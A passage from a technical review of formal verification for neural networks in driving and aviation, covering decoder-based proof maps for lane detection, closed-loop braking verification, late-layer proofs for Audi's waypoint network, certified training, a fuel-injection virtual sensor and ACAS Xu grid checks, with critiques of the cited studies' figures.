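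To fix failures, Serrano and colleagues propose using the decoder to generate more training images around the failing cells, then verifying the network again to check that it has not become worse elsewhere. They did not carry out either step. A network trained on generated images may learn the decoder's mistakes, and a second proof map made with the same decoder would then show an improvement that might not exist on camera images. Taking the new training images from the simulator would avoid this.

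### Broken lane markings

Worn paint is hard to describe with a formula, so in the second experiment Serrano and colleagues had a neural network learn it from images. They covered part of the marker with a diagonal mask in about half of the training images, leaving a gap of varying width. They then trained a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses whatever the known position does not explain about an image into a number z, called a latent variable, and the decoder redraws the image from d, θ and z. Changing z while holding d and θ fixed makes the gap wider or narrower.

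To achieve this separation, Serrano and colleagues had to make the encoder very small, with layers of 8 and 2 neurons, so that z would not also alter the marker's position. The original perception network could not handle the broken lines, so they replaced it with one that has a convolutional layer.

The grid divided distance and angle into 11 intervals each and z into two, for a total of 242 cells. The tolerance was 0.5.

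| | Intact marking | Broken marking |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Tolerance | 0.25 m | 0.5 |
| Proved | 218 (54.5%) | 89 (37%) |
| With a counterexample | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undecided | 126 (31.5%) | 65 (27%) |

The perception network, the grid and the tolerance also changed, so the drop from 54.5% to 37% does not measure the effect of worn paint. The ranges are again in doubt. Serrano and colleagues say the domain of distances and angles is identical to the first one, but they list distances from −1 to −0.75 and angles from −0.25 to 0.2. If those distances are in metres, a network that output −0.875 for every image would never be off by more than 12.5 centimetres and would pass in every cell, yet the trained network failed in 88 cells. Either it made errors of over half a metre on a range 25 centimetres wide, or the listed range or its unit is wrong.

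Even with correct ranges, the result would be hard to write into an ODD. A proof for z between 0 and 0.1 covers some set of gaps, but z has no unit, so someone would have to measure the gaps in the generated images to learn how much missing paint the proof allows.

### The cost of a third dimension

The first proof map took 208.43 hours, or about 31 minutes per cell, with up to five cells in progress at once. Cells with counterexamples generally finished sooner than those with proofs. If the engineers added the height of the sun as a third dimension with 20 steps, the grid would grow to 8,000 cells, and at the same rate the map would take 4,169 hours, or about 174 days. A fourth dimension with 20 steps would increase that to nine and a half years.

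These figures are probably too low, since dReal would also have to split its boxes along the new variables. The machine had 24 processor cores, though, and running 24 cells at once would reduce the 174 days to about 36 if memory allowed it. That is still a long time to wait after each retraining to find out whether it helped.

Much of the computing time comes from the choice of functions inside the networks. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) explains that engineers can use efficient linear arithmetic solvers for networks made only of linear pieces, such as those with ReLUs, while smooth functions such as tanh may require slower solvers like dReal. Serrano and colleagues chose dReal because it can handle almost any common type of layer.

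### From the decoder's images to the camera's

Every proof in the map concerns images that the decoder generates. Serrano and colleagues measured how close these are to the originals with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. The SSIM was 0.823 on the decoder's training images. It does not measure how well the decoder generates views between those images, which is the reason for using a decoder.

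Even a much higher SSIM score would not extend the proofs to camera images. SSIM averages over many pixels, so it can stay high when a marker is drawn one pixel too far to the side, an error that can shift the distance estimate. A more direct test would run the perception network on new simulator images from the proved cells and count errors above 25 centimetres. A single such error would show that a proved cell is not safe on the simulator's images, let alone on a road. Serrano and colleagues do not report this test.

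In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues at Stanford University used a better measure. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image their generator could produce for the same position. They used these distances to choose between two generators, one of which left out large parts of the runway's dashed centreline. The better generator did worst near the limits of the domain, where it drew an edge line at a slightly wrong angle. If Serrano and colleagues' decoder makes similar errors at the corners of their map, those errors may have caused some of the 56 failing cells.

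These distances could also help close part of the gap. If every camera image lies within a distance r of an image that the generator produces for the same position, then a proof that the property holds in a ball of radius r around every generated image also covers the camera images. Katz and colleagues mention combining their generator with pixel noise as future work. However, the bounds get looser as r grows, and a distance measured on training images may not hold for other images.

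### Proofs about a moving vehicle

Katz and colleagues verified a closed-loop system in which an aircraft steers itself along a runway using a camera, so each steering command affects the next image. They divided the range of sideways positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells, computed the possible steering angles for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that, for the images their generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions on it. The proof allows the perception network to make errors as long as they don't take the aircraft off the runway.

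This method's weakness is that small overestimates add up. After each step, it must enlarge the computed set of possible positions to fill whole cells, and it starts the next step from the enlarged set. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) join several steps of generator, controller and vehicle motion into one large network and bound it as a whole. On the runway problem, the older method's final set of positions was 175% larger than theirs. They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle using images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the older method could not prove any starting state safe.

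In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett report a complete map for the greyscale version of this problem. Each of its 10,000 cells covers a range of distances to the obstacle and a range of speeds. They first simulate many starting points in each cell to find collisions. For the remaining cells, they compute forwards from the start to find the states the car could reach. Where the result is too loose to rule out a collision, they stop partway and compute backwards from the collision to show that the car cannot reach it.

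| Image generator | Verification by | Safe | With a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided turned out to be safe, so nearly all were undecided because of the method's limits rather than hidden failures. The same might be true of the 126 undecided cells in the lane-marker map, but nobody has shown it. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed most of the undecided cells in the colour version.

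However, a collision in a cell does not necessarily mean that perception failed. Full braking in this model decelerates the car at about 7.9 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 14 metres to stop. If it starts closer than that, it hits the obstacle whatever the network outputs, and retraining cannot help. Identifying which failures come from perception therefore requires a map of distance errors, like that of Serrano and colleagues, because a map of the closed loop shows only where the whole system is safe.

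### Better decoders and fewer wasted cells

Katz et al. and Cai et al. used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN's latent variables are random numbers with no physical meaning, like z in the broken-marking experiment. The verifier must cover the whole range of these numbers, including combinations that produce images no camera would capture. Three later designs deal with this differently.

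Abu Zaid and colleagues use a generator that produces its most typical images from a simple region of latent values. An engineer can size this region to cover any chosen share of the total probability, and so could ask for a proof over the most typical 95% of images, as the generator models them. The generator is also piecewise linear, so the faster solvers can handle it.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables, as in Serrano and colleagues' first experiment. They train the decoder to match both the camera image and the action the controller takes in response to it, with extra weight on the pixels that affect the action. Across four control problems, the computed range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, the decoder produces only one image per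 position, so the proofs cover no variation in light or paint. The decoder is also fitted to a particular controller, so engineers who retrain the controller would have to check whether the decoder still matches it.

Geng and colleagues also save time on the grid. They cut undecided cells that contain both good and bad starting states along the predicted boundary between the two. The other undecided cells are uniform but have loose bounds, and they cut those along the dimension that most changes the controller's actions. On a four-dimensional simulation of a cart balancing a pole, this left an undecided share of 8.18% within 800 seconds, compared with 21.88% when halving every dimension. The proofs cover only 20 control steps, or 0.4 seconds of balancing.

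Akinwande and colleagues keep latent variables but give them a physical meaning, such as the lighting, and a stated range. These variables can only rescale and shift the brightness of whole layers of the image, so the positions of objects still depend on the vehicle's state. Serrano and colleagues had to shrink their encoder to get a similar separation. Because the proof covers a range of lighting conditions instead of a range of z, it can be written into an ODD. It also covers lighting that changes arbitrarily at every control step, 20 times a second, which makes the property harder to prove than necessary.

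This decoder also produces better images. On colour frames not used in its training, it reached an SSIM of 0.823 with 29,000 parameters, against 0.489 for a GAN with 3.86 million. Serrano and colleagues reached the same SSIM, but the two results are not comparable, because a braking scene in colour is much harder to generate than a black-and-white line. The greyscale map, in which every cell is settled, relies on the older GAN, whose images resemble the simulator's rather poorly (SSIM 0.449).

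Verification still limits which perception network engineers can use. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original distance estimator with a smaller one that is easier to verify. The smaller network's average error was 38 centimetres, compared with 17 for the original, but within 10 GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with it and 10 with the original.

The images are also still small. Geng and colleagues use greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, and *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), which uses an image generator to train and verify controllers, is limited to greyscale images of fairly low resolution. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their decoders only on simulated frames, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the decoder to the camera it replaces. They list training on real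 camera data as a next step.

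## Waypoint prediction from camera images: road conditions recognised inside the network

A verifier that starts from generated images has to analyse every layer of the perception network, and a network for a production car can have millions of neurons. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore left most of the layers out of the proof in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019, presented at DATE 2020). They tried this on a network from Audi.

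Audi's network is an example of direct perception, which turns a camera image directly into output a controller can use. It outputs the next waypoint (the point the car should drive towards) and an orientation. A conventional system first detects lane markings and other road users, then works out where to drive. The Audi network serves as a standby.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove, among other properties, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. "Far left" is easy to specify as a limit on the output, but there is no formula in pixel values for a right bend, just as there is none for low sun. If every possible image is allowed as input, the verifier always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they look so unlike camera images (some have no texture at all).

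### A recogniser on the late layers

Cheng and colleagues train a small second network to recognise the road condition. They call it an input property characterizer, here simply a recogniser. The procedure has five steps:

1. People label each training image according to whether the road bends right.
2. Engineers choose a layer close to the output of the perception network and record the values of its neurons for every training image.
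3. They train the recogniser to output 1 for a right bend and 0 otherwise, with only these neuron values as its input. It must be correct on every training image.
4. They note the lowest and highest value that each neuron took.
5. A solver searches within these ranges for neuron values that make the recogniser output 1 and put the waypoint far left. If none exist, the property holds for all values within the ranges.

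Let n stand for the values of the chosen layer, R(n) for the recogniser's output, F(n) for the waypoint and S for the set of allowed values. The property to prove is

F(n) is not far left for any n in S with R(n) = 1.

The recogniser and the waypoint both depend on the image only through n. If no n in S combines a recognised right bend with a far-left waypoint, then no image whose n lies in S can produce that combination. The solver can therefore ignore the earlier layers. The late layers of the Audi network contain only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which in a trained network just rescales and shifts each value. A mixed-integer program like the one in Tiler can handle these layers exactly.

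The recognised condition serves as the cell. Its edges are less precise than a grid cell's because they depend on where the people labelling the images think a straight road ends and a bend begins.

### Why the proof depends on the recorded ranges

Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons with non-negative values a and b. The waypoint lies a − b metres to the right of straight ahead, and the recogniser outputs 1 when a is at least 1. In the recorded data, a ranges from 0 to 3 and b from 0 to 2. Whenever the recogniser outputs 1, a − b is therefore at least 1 − 2 = −1, so the waypoint is at most 1 metre to the left. If "far left" means more than 2 metres, this proves the property. Without the limit on b, the solver could return a = 1 and b = 4, which would put the waypoint 3 metres to the left, and the proof would fail.

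Bound propagation from the pixels could provide a range for b that holds for every image, but after many layers that range is likely to be too wide for a proof. It also covers the textureless images that experts reject. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose using the recorded ranges and accepting that the proof assumes every image in the ODD produces values within S. Training images cannot guarantee this. If none of them shows a low sun, glare might push b to 4 during driving.

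The vehicle therefore needs a run-time monitor that compares each neuron's value with its range and warns when a value falls outside it. The proof applies to every image that doesn't trigger a warning. Cheng and colleagues argue that engineers should monitor these neurons even without a proof. Neurons in late layers represent high-level features, so an unusual value may be a sign that the training data were incomplete or that the vehicle has left its ODD.

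A vehicle can be outside its ODD without triggering a warning, since an unfamiliar scene can produce ordinary neuron values. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of runway detection, uses one monitor for the ODD, which checks whether the aircraft is within the permitted landing cone, and another that checks the detector's internal values against recorded boxes.

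Like Tiler's boxes, the ranges also allow combinations that no image produces, such as 0 and 10 for two neurons that never differ by more than 1. Cheng and colleagues found that ranges alone were often not enough for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In a layer of 100 neurons, this adds 99 differences to monitor, compared with 4,950 for all pairs. But the order of neurons within a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the neurons that vary together are not necessarily neighbours.

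The size of S also mattered in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), which examines CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The verifier searched regions meant to contain the internal values of typical images of one class, and it found much stronger violations as the regions grew.

Tight ranges, however, lead to false warnings. If engineers set each neuron's range to the lowest and highest values recorded over 10,000 independent images, a new image of the same kind has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of producing a value outside a given neuron's range. With 100 neurons, up to 2% of ordinary images could trigger a warning, or up to one every five seconds for a camera delivering ten images a second. Convolutional layers make this worse because their values change whenever an object moves within the image. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient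 Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) avoids this by summarising each filter's output over the whole image before setting the ranges.

### What they could and could not prove

The data came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany and included different weather and lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved that, for neuron values within S, the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in a right bend. They suspect the main reason is a limitation of the network itself.

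That may be right, but there are other possible reasons. In the toy example, the values a = 1 and b = 1 lie within the ranges, make the recogniser output 1 and put the waypoint straight ahead. But perhaps no image of a right bend produces these values. The property may also be too strict. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the road 20 metres ahead is only 20 centimetres off straight ahead. If "straight" included deviations of that size, even a perfect network would violate the property. Cheng and colleagues do not give the thresholds they used.

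A counterexample from the solver is a list of neuron values, not an image, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is realistic. Engineers could search their recordings for images that produce similar values and check the waypoints the network predicts for them. Without such a check, the property should appear as undecided on a reliability map.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes, but the recogniser did barely better than chance. They explain this with information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that reduces a large image to a few numbers discards whatever its output does not need. If the waypoint does not depend on traffic in the next lane, the late layers need not represent it. For such cases, they suggest using more data or deliberately altered images to search for counterexamples.

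A good waypoint network should give the same waypoint in sunshine and in rain, so its late layers may contain little information about the weather. This would limit the method's use for ODD analysis, because weather and light are among the main attributes of an ODD. Engineers could attach the recogniser to an earlier layer, but the solver would then have more layers to analyse.

### When the recogniser is wrong

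The proof assumes that the recogniser is correct for every image, including those it has never seen. No classifier trained on examples can promise this. Cheng and colleagues respond by dividing all images into four groups and giving each a probability:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser outputs 1 | α: the proof applies, as intended | β: the proof applies, though not needed |
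| Recogniser outputs 0 | γ: the proof misses these images | 1 − α − β − γ: no proof needed |

Only γ weakens the guarantee, which then holds with probability 1 − γ. An added condition is that the network's output must not steer the car far left on any training image of a right bend that the recogniser missed. The errors in β do not affect safety, but they make the proof harder. If the recogniser outputs 1 for some straight roads, the solver cannot prove that the waypoint is never straight ahead.

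When the condition is rare, 1 − γ can be high even if the recogniser misses many cases. If 1% of images show a sharp right bend and the recogniser misses half of those images, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, although the proof does not cover the missed half. The share of sharp right bends that the recogniser misses, γ/(α + γ), is more informative, and here it is 50%.

A more serious problem is that the recogniser and the waypoint depend on the same early layers. Suppose glare hides a lane marking in a right bend, and the early layers turn the image into the same late features as a left bend. The recogniser then outputs 0, and the waypoint is far left. The solver does not find this failure because it only searches cases where the recogniser outputs 1, and the monitor does not warn because the feature values are ordinary. The images in γ may therefore be the ones on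 which the network fails. The proof rules out a contradiction between the late features and the waypoint, but testing is still needed to check whether those features match the road.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a recogniser that works on the image itself, for instance to detect a stop sign, and recommends training it on different data from the network under verification to avoid systematic errors. Because this recogniser does not share the network's early layers, the verifier has to analyse both networks starting from the pixels. Cheng and colleagues set out to avoid this.

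### Widening the ranges and reusing the proof

When values fall outside the recorded ranges, engineers can widen the ranges and prove the property again. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane on a race track. The car's network turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into one number, the horizontal position of the next waypoint in the image. They verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, using recorded ranges plus a margin. Then they drove the car and widened the ranges whenever an image produced a value outside them.

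The new proof can reuse part of the old one, which contains a range for every later layer. All values within such a range lead to a safe output, so the new proof only has to show that the widened inputs still produce values inside the old range at some later layer. In Cheng and Yan's example, two inputs vary from −1 to 1, and interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 12 for a neuron two layers later. If the inputs can rise to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives 12.4, which exceeds the old limit. An exact calculation for just these two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

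In four test cases, the proof for the widened ranges took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. The old proof can also be reused after retraining if every new layer still maps the old range of its inputs into the old range of its outputs. Checking this took between 4.19% and 37.52% of the original time, with parts of the check run in parallel. However, Cheng and Yan kept the convolutional layers fixed and fine-tuned only the rest. If the weights change too much, the old ranges no longer hold and the whole proof may have to be repeated.

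Someone still has to look at the images that trigger warnings. If a dirty lens pushes a neuron out of its range and the engineers widen the range without checking why, the monitor will no longer warn of dirty lenses.

### Training with a tolerance and interval bounds

Engineers can include the bounds in a network's training instead of verifying the network after it is finished. In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, Cheng (2019) starts from the observation that the labels are inexact. When people marked the centre of the lane twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two marks commonly differed by 10 pixels, so there is little point in training a network to match such a label exactly.

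Cheng therefore sets a tolerance Δ, which could also come from a contract between a carmaker and a supplier. The training error e is zero if the output lies within Δ of the label. Otherwise, e is the distance from the output to the nearest end of the tolerance interval. Training minimises the average of the squared errors, so only outputs outside the tolerance add to the quantity being minimised.

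To make the network robust, Cheng takes the neuron values at a late layer for each training image and allows each of them to vary by up to κ in either direction. Interval arithmetic carries these ranges to the output. If a neuron adds its two inputs with weights 2 and −3, and each input can vary by 0.01, then the sum can vary by 2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.05. At the output, this gives a lower bound L and an upper bound U. The robust training error is the average of the errors at both ends:

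½(e(L) + e(U)).

For example, if the tolerance interval runs from −1 to 4 and the output bounds are −2 and 5.5, the lower bound is 1 outside the interval and the upper bound is 1.5 outside. The error is the average of these two distances, 1.25. Training reduces the error by pulling both bounds into the interval. The calculation starts at a late layer, so the amount of computation it needs does not depend on how many convolutional layers come before.

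If this error is zero for a training image, every image whose late values lie within κ of the training image's values gets an output within Δ of the training image's label. But Cheng notes that the loss never approaches zero in practice, so the guarantee cannot hold for the whole training set. He does not report how many images it holds for.

Cheng used road images from the public TuSimple dataset, converted to greyscale and reduced to 320 by 128 pixels. The network had to find the horizontal position of the centre of the car's own lane at a fixed height in the image. He trained 20 networks for 30 passes through the data, varying only their random starting weights. He then trained the best six for another 10 passes with the robust error. For the network he describes in most detail, Δ was 10 pixels and κ was 0.01.

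To compare the networks before and after robust training, he shifted every pixel in each image by the same amount ε, up or down, in the direction that most increases the error. He recorded the smallest ε that moved an originally perfect output by 80 pixels. In some networks, a large share of the images needed a larger ε afterwards, while in others the change was small. Average accuracy stayed about the same.

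This is weak evidence for the method. The robust networks were trained for 10 more passes than the networks they were compared with, which may explain part of the gain. A stronger attack that alters the image in several steps might also succeed with a smaller ε.

Chance is another possible explanation. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of images for which a verifier could prove robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. These networks had ordinary training, so the spread may differ for robust training. Still, if a reliability map improves after a single retraining run, much of the improvement may be due to a lucky seed. Le and Cao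 also warn against picking the seed with the most proofs, because on images of the surface of Mars, a network's robustness on half of the test images was only weakly related to its robustness on the other half.

Cheng acknowledges that even a perfectly trained network would have proofs only around its training data, which is not enough for parts of the ODD far from that data. A network trained on daytime images could meet the criterion everywhere in its training set and still fail at night. An engineer also cannot tell which changes in the road or the light correspond to a κ of 0.01. And if the early layers give a new scene nearly the same late values as a training scene, the guarantee ties the new scene's output to the training scene's label, which may be wrong for the new scene.

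### Certified training in 2026

Training with bounds has since become its own field, called certified training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods rely mainly on interval bounds. These bounds are loose, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that networks are easier to optimise with them than with tighter bounds. Verifiers apply tighter bounds after training.

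Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared the main methods on small photographs, tuning each over a wide range of settings. IBP is plain training with interval bounds. SABR and MTL-IBP combine the bounds with a search for harmful pixel changes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed pixel change. These are some of the best trade-offs they found:

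| Photographs | Allowed change per pixel value (of 255) | Method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Raising the allowed change from 2 steps to 8 cuts certified accuracy by almost half and makes the network perform much worse on unchanged images. At 8 steps, IBP, a 2019 method, does about as well as the newer methods, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger changes has stalled. Even these figures overstate performance, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of choosing the training settings on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images,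 the results were worse.

All of these networks classify photographs, whereas a waypoint network outputs a position, so the tolerance Δ would have to define which positions count as correct. The allowed changes are also far smaller than those glare causes. Cheng's choice of a late layer might avoid this problem, since a large change in the pixels can change the features only slightly, but only if the early layers already suppress the effect of glare.

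## Embedded networks with few inputs: fuel injection, collision avoidance and driving

Many networks in vehicles and aircraft take measured quantities as input, such as a distance, a speed or a sensor voltage, rather than camera images. The ODD sets a minimum and a maximum for each quantity, so the domain is a box with one dimension per input, and it can be divided completely into smaller boxes, or cells. A proof for a cell applies directly to the values the network will receive, so it doesn't depend on how closely a generated image resembles a real one. Engineers still have to specify which outputs are correct, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

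### A fuel-injection sensor with a guaranteed error

A virtual sensor is a program that estimates a quantity from the readings of other sensors. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes one that Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch developed to estimate how much fuel enters an engine during a short interval. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor over that interval and a single reading from another, whose value barely changes in that time. All inputs and the output are scaled from 0 to 1. The network has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons because it has to fit on the engine controller.

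The performance specification limits the error under sensor noise. Based on the noise in their measurements, Wong and colleagues let every reading in the series vary by 1% and the single reading by 0.1%. For a recording with true quantity y, they compute a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the network's output over all such variations. The relative error is then at most

max(|ℓ − y|, |u − y|) / y.

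For example, if the true quantity y is 0.5 and the output can range from 0.46 to 0.57, the worst error is 0.07, or 14% of y. Wong and colleagues average this figure over 1,000 test recordings.

Two methods compute the bounds ℓ and u. A mixed-integer program, as in Tiler, finds the exact worst case and takes 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 recordings. A looser bound, based on optimisation duality, is quick enough to recompute at every training step. Robust training minimises the larger of (ℓ − y)² and (u − y)² instead of the ordinary squared error.

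Wong and colleagues also tried targeted robust training. It adds the ordinary error on all the data, with a weight of 0.8, to the worst-case error on recordings with a true quantity of at least 0.6, with a weight of 0.2. They chose this range because accuracy typically matters more for large injections. The table gives the average relative error without noise, followed by the proven worst case:

| True quantity | Standard training | Robust training | Targeted robust training |
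|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 16.0% / 125.4% | 19.8% / 34.5% | 14.3% / 107.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 8.2% / 48.4% | 11.5% / 17.1% | 7.3% / 37.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.5% / 28.9% | 9.5% / 13.5% | 5.7% / 20.9% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.9% / 19.8% | 7.3% / 10.4% | 3.2% / 12.0% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2.5% / 15.1% | 6.8% / 9.1% | 2.8% / 9.0% |
| All | 6.6% / 45.6% | 10.8% / 16.5% | 6.5% / 35.6% |

Robust training cuts the worst-case error from 45.6% to 16.5% but raises the error without noise from 6.6% to 10.8%. For quantities above 0.8, targeted training achieves the same worst-case error as robust training, with less than half the error without noise. However, it makes the network slightly less accurate between 0.4 and 0.6, which doesn't show in the overall average.

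The relative errors at small quantities are huge partly because the same absolute error is a larger share of a small injection. For standard training, multiplying each worst-case relative error by the midpoint of its range gives an absolute error between about 0.125 and 0.145 in every range. The network is therefore about equally sensitive to noise at all quantities.

Random noise raised the standard network's average error only to 8.8%, compared with 45.6% in the worst case, which requires a particular pattern of errors across the readings. The worst case matters even though nobody is attacking the sensor, because drift or electrical interference can shift many readings together, which independent random noise almost never does. The proven bound covers any such pattern as long as each reading stays within its limit.

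The 16.5% is an average, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a much larger error on a single recording. It also covers only small boxes around the test recordings. Dividing the whole domain into cells would be impractical for a long series, since halving each range once makes about a million cells for 20 readings.

The ranges in the table are also ranges of the true quantity, which is not available to the controller while the engine runs. If the targeted network's estimate is 0.62, the true quantity may be 0.55, for which the average guarantee is 20.9% instead of 12.0%.

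### ACAS Xu: covering the whole input box

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so an analysis can cover their whole domain. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* does this for one of them. It is a vendor's guide to using functions in the 2026 release of MATLAB, not an independent evaluation.

The ODD in the example is the full range of the five inputs. MathWorks divides each range into 12 equal intervals:

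| Input | Range | Width of a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 0 to 60,760 ft | 5,063 ft (1.5 km) |
| Direction to the other aircraft | −180° to 180° | 30° |
| Heading of the other aircraft | −180° to 180° | 30° |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 92 ft/s |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s |

This makes 12⁵ = 248,832 cells. For each cell, the program runs the network at the centre and records which of five advisories it gives ("clear of conflict" or one of four turns). It then uses bound propagation to try to prove that the network gives the same advisory everywhere in the cell.

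The program verified 88,334 cells, or 35.5% of the ODD. It reported no cell as violated and left 160,498 cells (64.5%) unproven. The advisory in every verified cell was "clear of conflict", so the demonstration verified no situation in which the network advises a turn.

Although the violated column shows zero, a network that sometimes advises a turn must change its advisory inside some of the 160,498 unproven cells. Neighbouring cells share a face, so if the advisory were constant in every cell, it would be the same throughout the ODD. An engineer could find many of the cells where it changes by running the network at the cell corners and looking for cells whose corners get different advisories. This would take little time, because the grid has only 13⁵ = 371,293 distinct corners.

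A change of advisory is not necessarily a fault, because the network has to switch from "clear of conflict" to a turn somewhere. Smaller cells would reduce the unproven share, but some cells will always contain such a switch. The labels in this example come from the network itself, so a constant advisory is not necessarily correct, and a network that output "clear of conflict" for every input would score 100%.

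A more useful map would need a specification of the correct advisory, at least for situations where a wrong one is dangerous. Computing time was not the obstacle. The check took 16.1 seconds for all the cells, whereas the lane-marker map needed about 31 minutes per cell. Even with 24 intervals per input, or about 8 million cells, the check would take under nine minutes at the same rate.

#### Pairs of points in different cells

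MathWorks also considers a stricter property, global stability, which requires any two inputs in the ODD less than a set distance apart to give similar scores. Proving this within each cell is not enough, because two very close inputs can lie in neighbouring cells. Adding copies of the grid shifted by half a cell solves this, because any two inputs up to half a cell apart then share a cell in at least one grid. Each of the five dimensions can be shifted or not, so there are 2⁵ = 32 grids.

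The explanation is correct, but the printed code shifts the grids by a whole cell. The shifted cells then coincide with the original ones, and pairs on either side of a face still share no cell. The second calculation took 480.7 seconds and gave the same largest difference in scores as the first, 205,590, as it must if the added cells are copies. Halving the shift would fix the error.

#### Cells with slanted sides

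A grid may also use far more cells than necessary, because the boundaries where a network's behaviour changes rarely line up with the input axes. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) illustrates this with a small network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y as x + ReLU(y − x). The ReLU switches on along the diagonal where y = x. Cuts at fixed values of x or y always leave some boxes that the diagonal crosses, and the bounds in those boxes stay loose. A single cut along the diagonal divides the input space into two parts, and the network is linear on each.

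Their tool, DCut, makes its cuts this way. In 93.5% of the problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark, it needed fewer parts than ReluVal, an older tool that cuts only along the axes. In one case it verified 17,532 parts instead of 621,592. But it was faster in only 11.6% of them, because every slanted cut requires solving extra optimisation problems. Hjort and Rezine did not compare it with α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition.

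Slanted cells are also harder to use in an ODD, though this doesn't matter for a single yes-or-no proof. An engineer can write "distance over 20,000 feet" into the operating conditions and check it in flight, but a limit on a weighted sum of distance, speed and two angles means little to a pilot.

### Driver take-over: regions found in the data

When an automated car reaches the edge of its ODD, the driver may have to take over. *DeepTake* (2020) describes a network that uses measurements of the driver's body and data from the vehicle to predict whether the driver will react, how long the reaction will take and how well the driver will then steer. SafeSCAD, a research project on driving shared between people and automation, uses these predictions to manage the driver's attention.

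Recorded drivers cover the input space of such a network very unevenly, and many combinations of values may never occur. An even grid would waste most of its cells on them. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe an alternative that starts from the recordings:

1. Group similar recordings into clusters, and keep dividing the clusters until all the recordings in each have the same label, such as "slow reaction".
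2. Find the centre of each cluster.
3. Use a verifier to find a radius around the centre within which the network provably gives the same label.
4. Store the centre and the radius as a safe region.

Suppose a cluster contains 40 recordings of slow reactions, and the farthest lies 0.15 from the centre on a common scale. If the verifier can prove the label only up to a distance of 0.1, the safe region has that radius and does not cover the recordings farther out. Those recordings could lie close to a point where the network's output changes, or the verifier may have failed to find a proof.

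The regions tend to be larger than those around single recordings, but they do not fill the domain. The space between them is undecided, like an unproven cell of a grid, and may be much larger than the regions themselves, because balls fill very little of a high-dimensional space.

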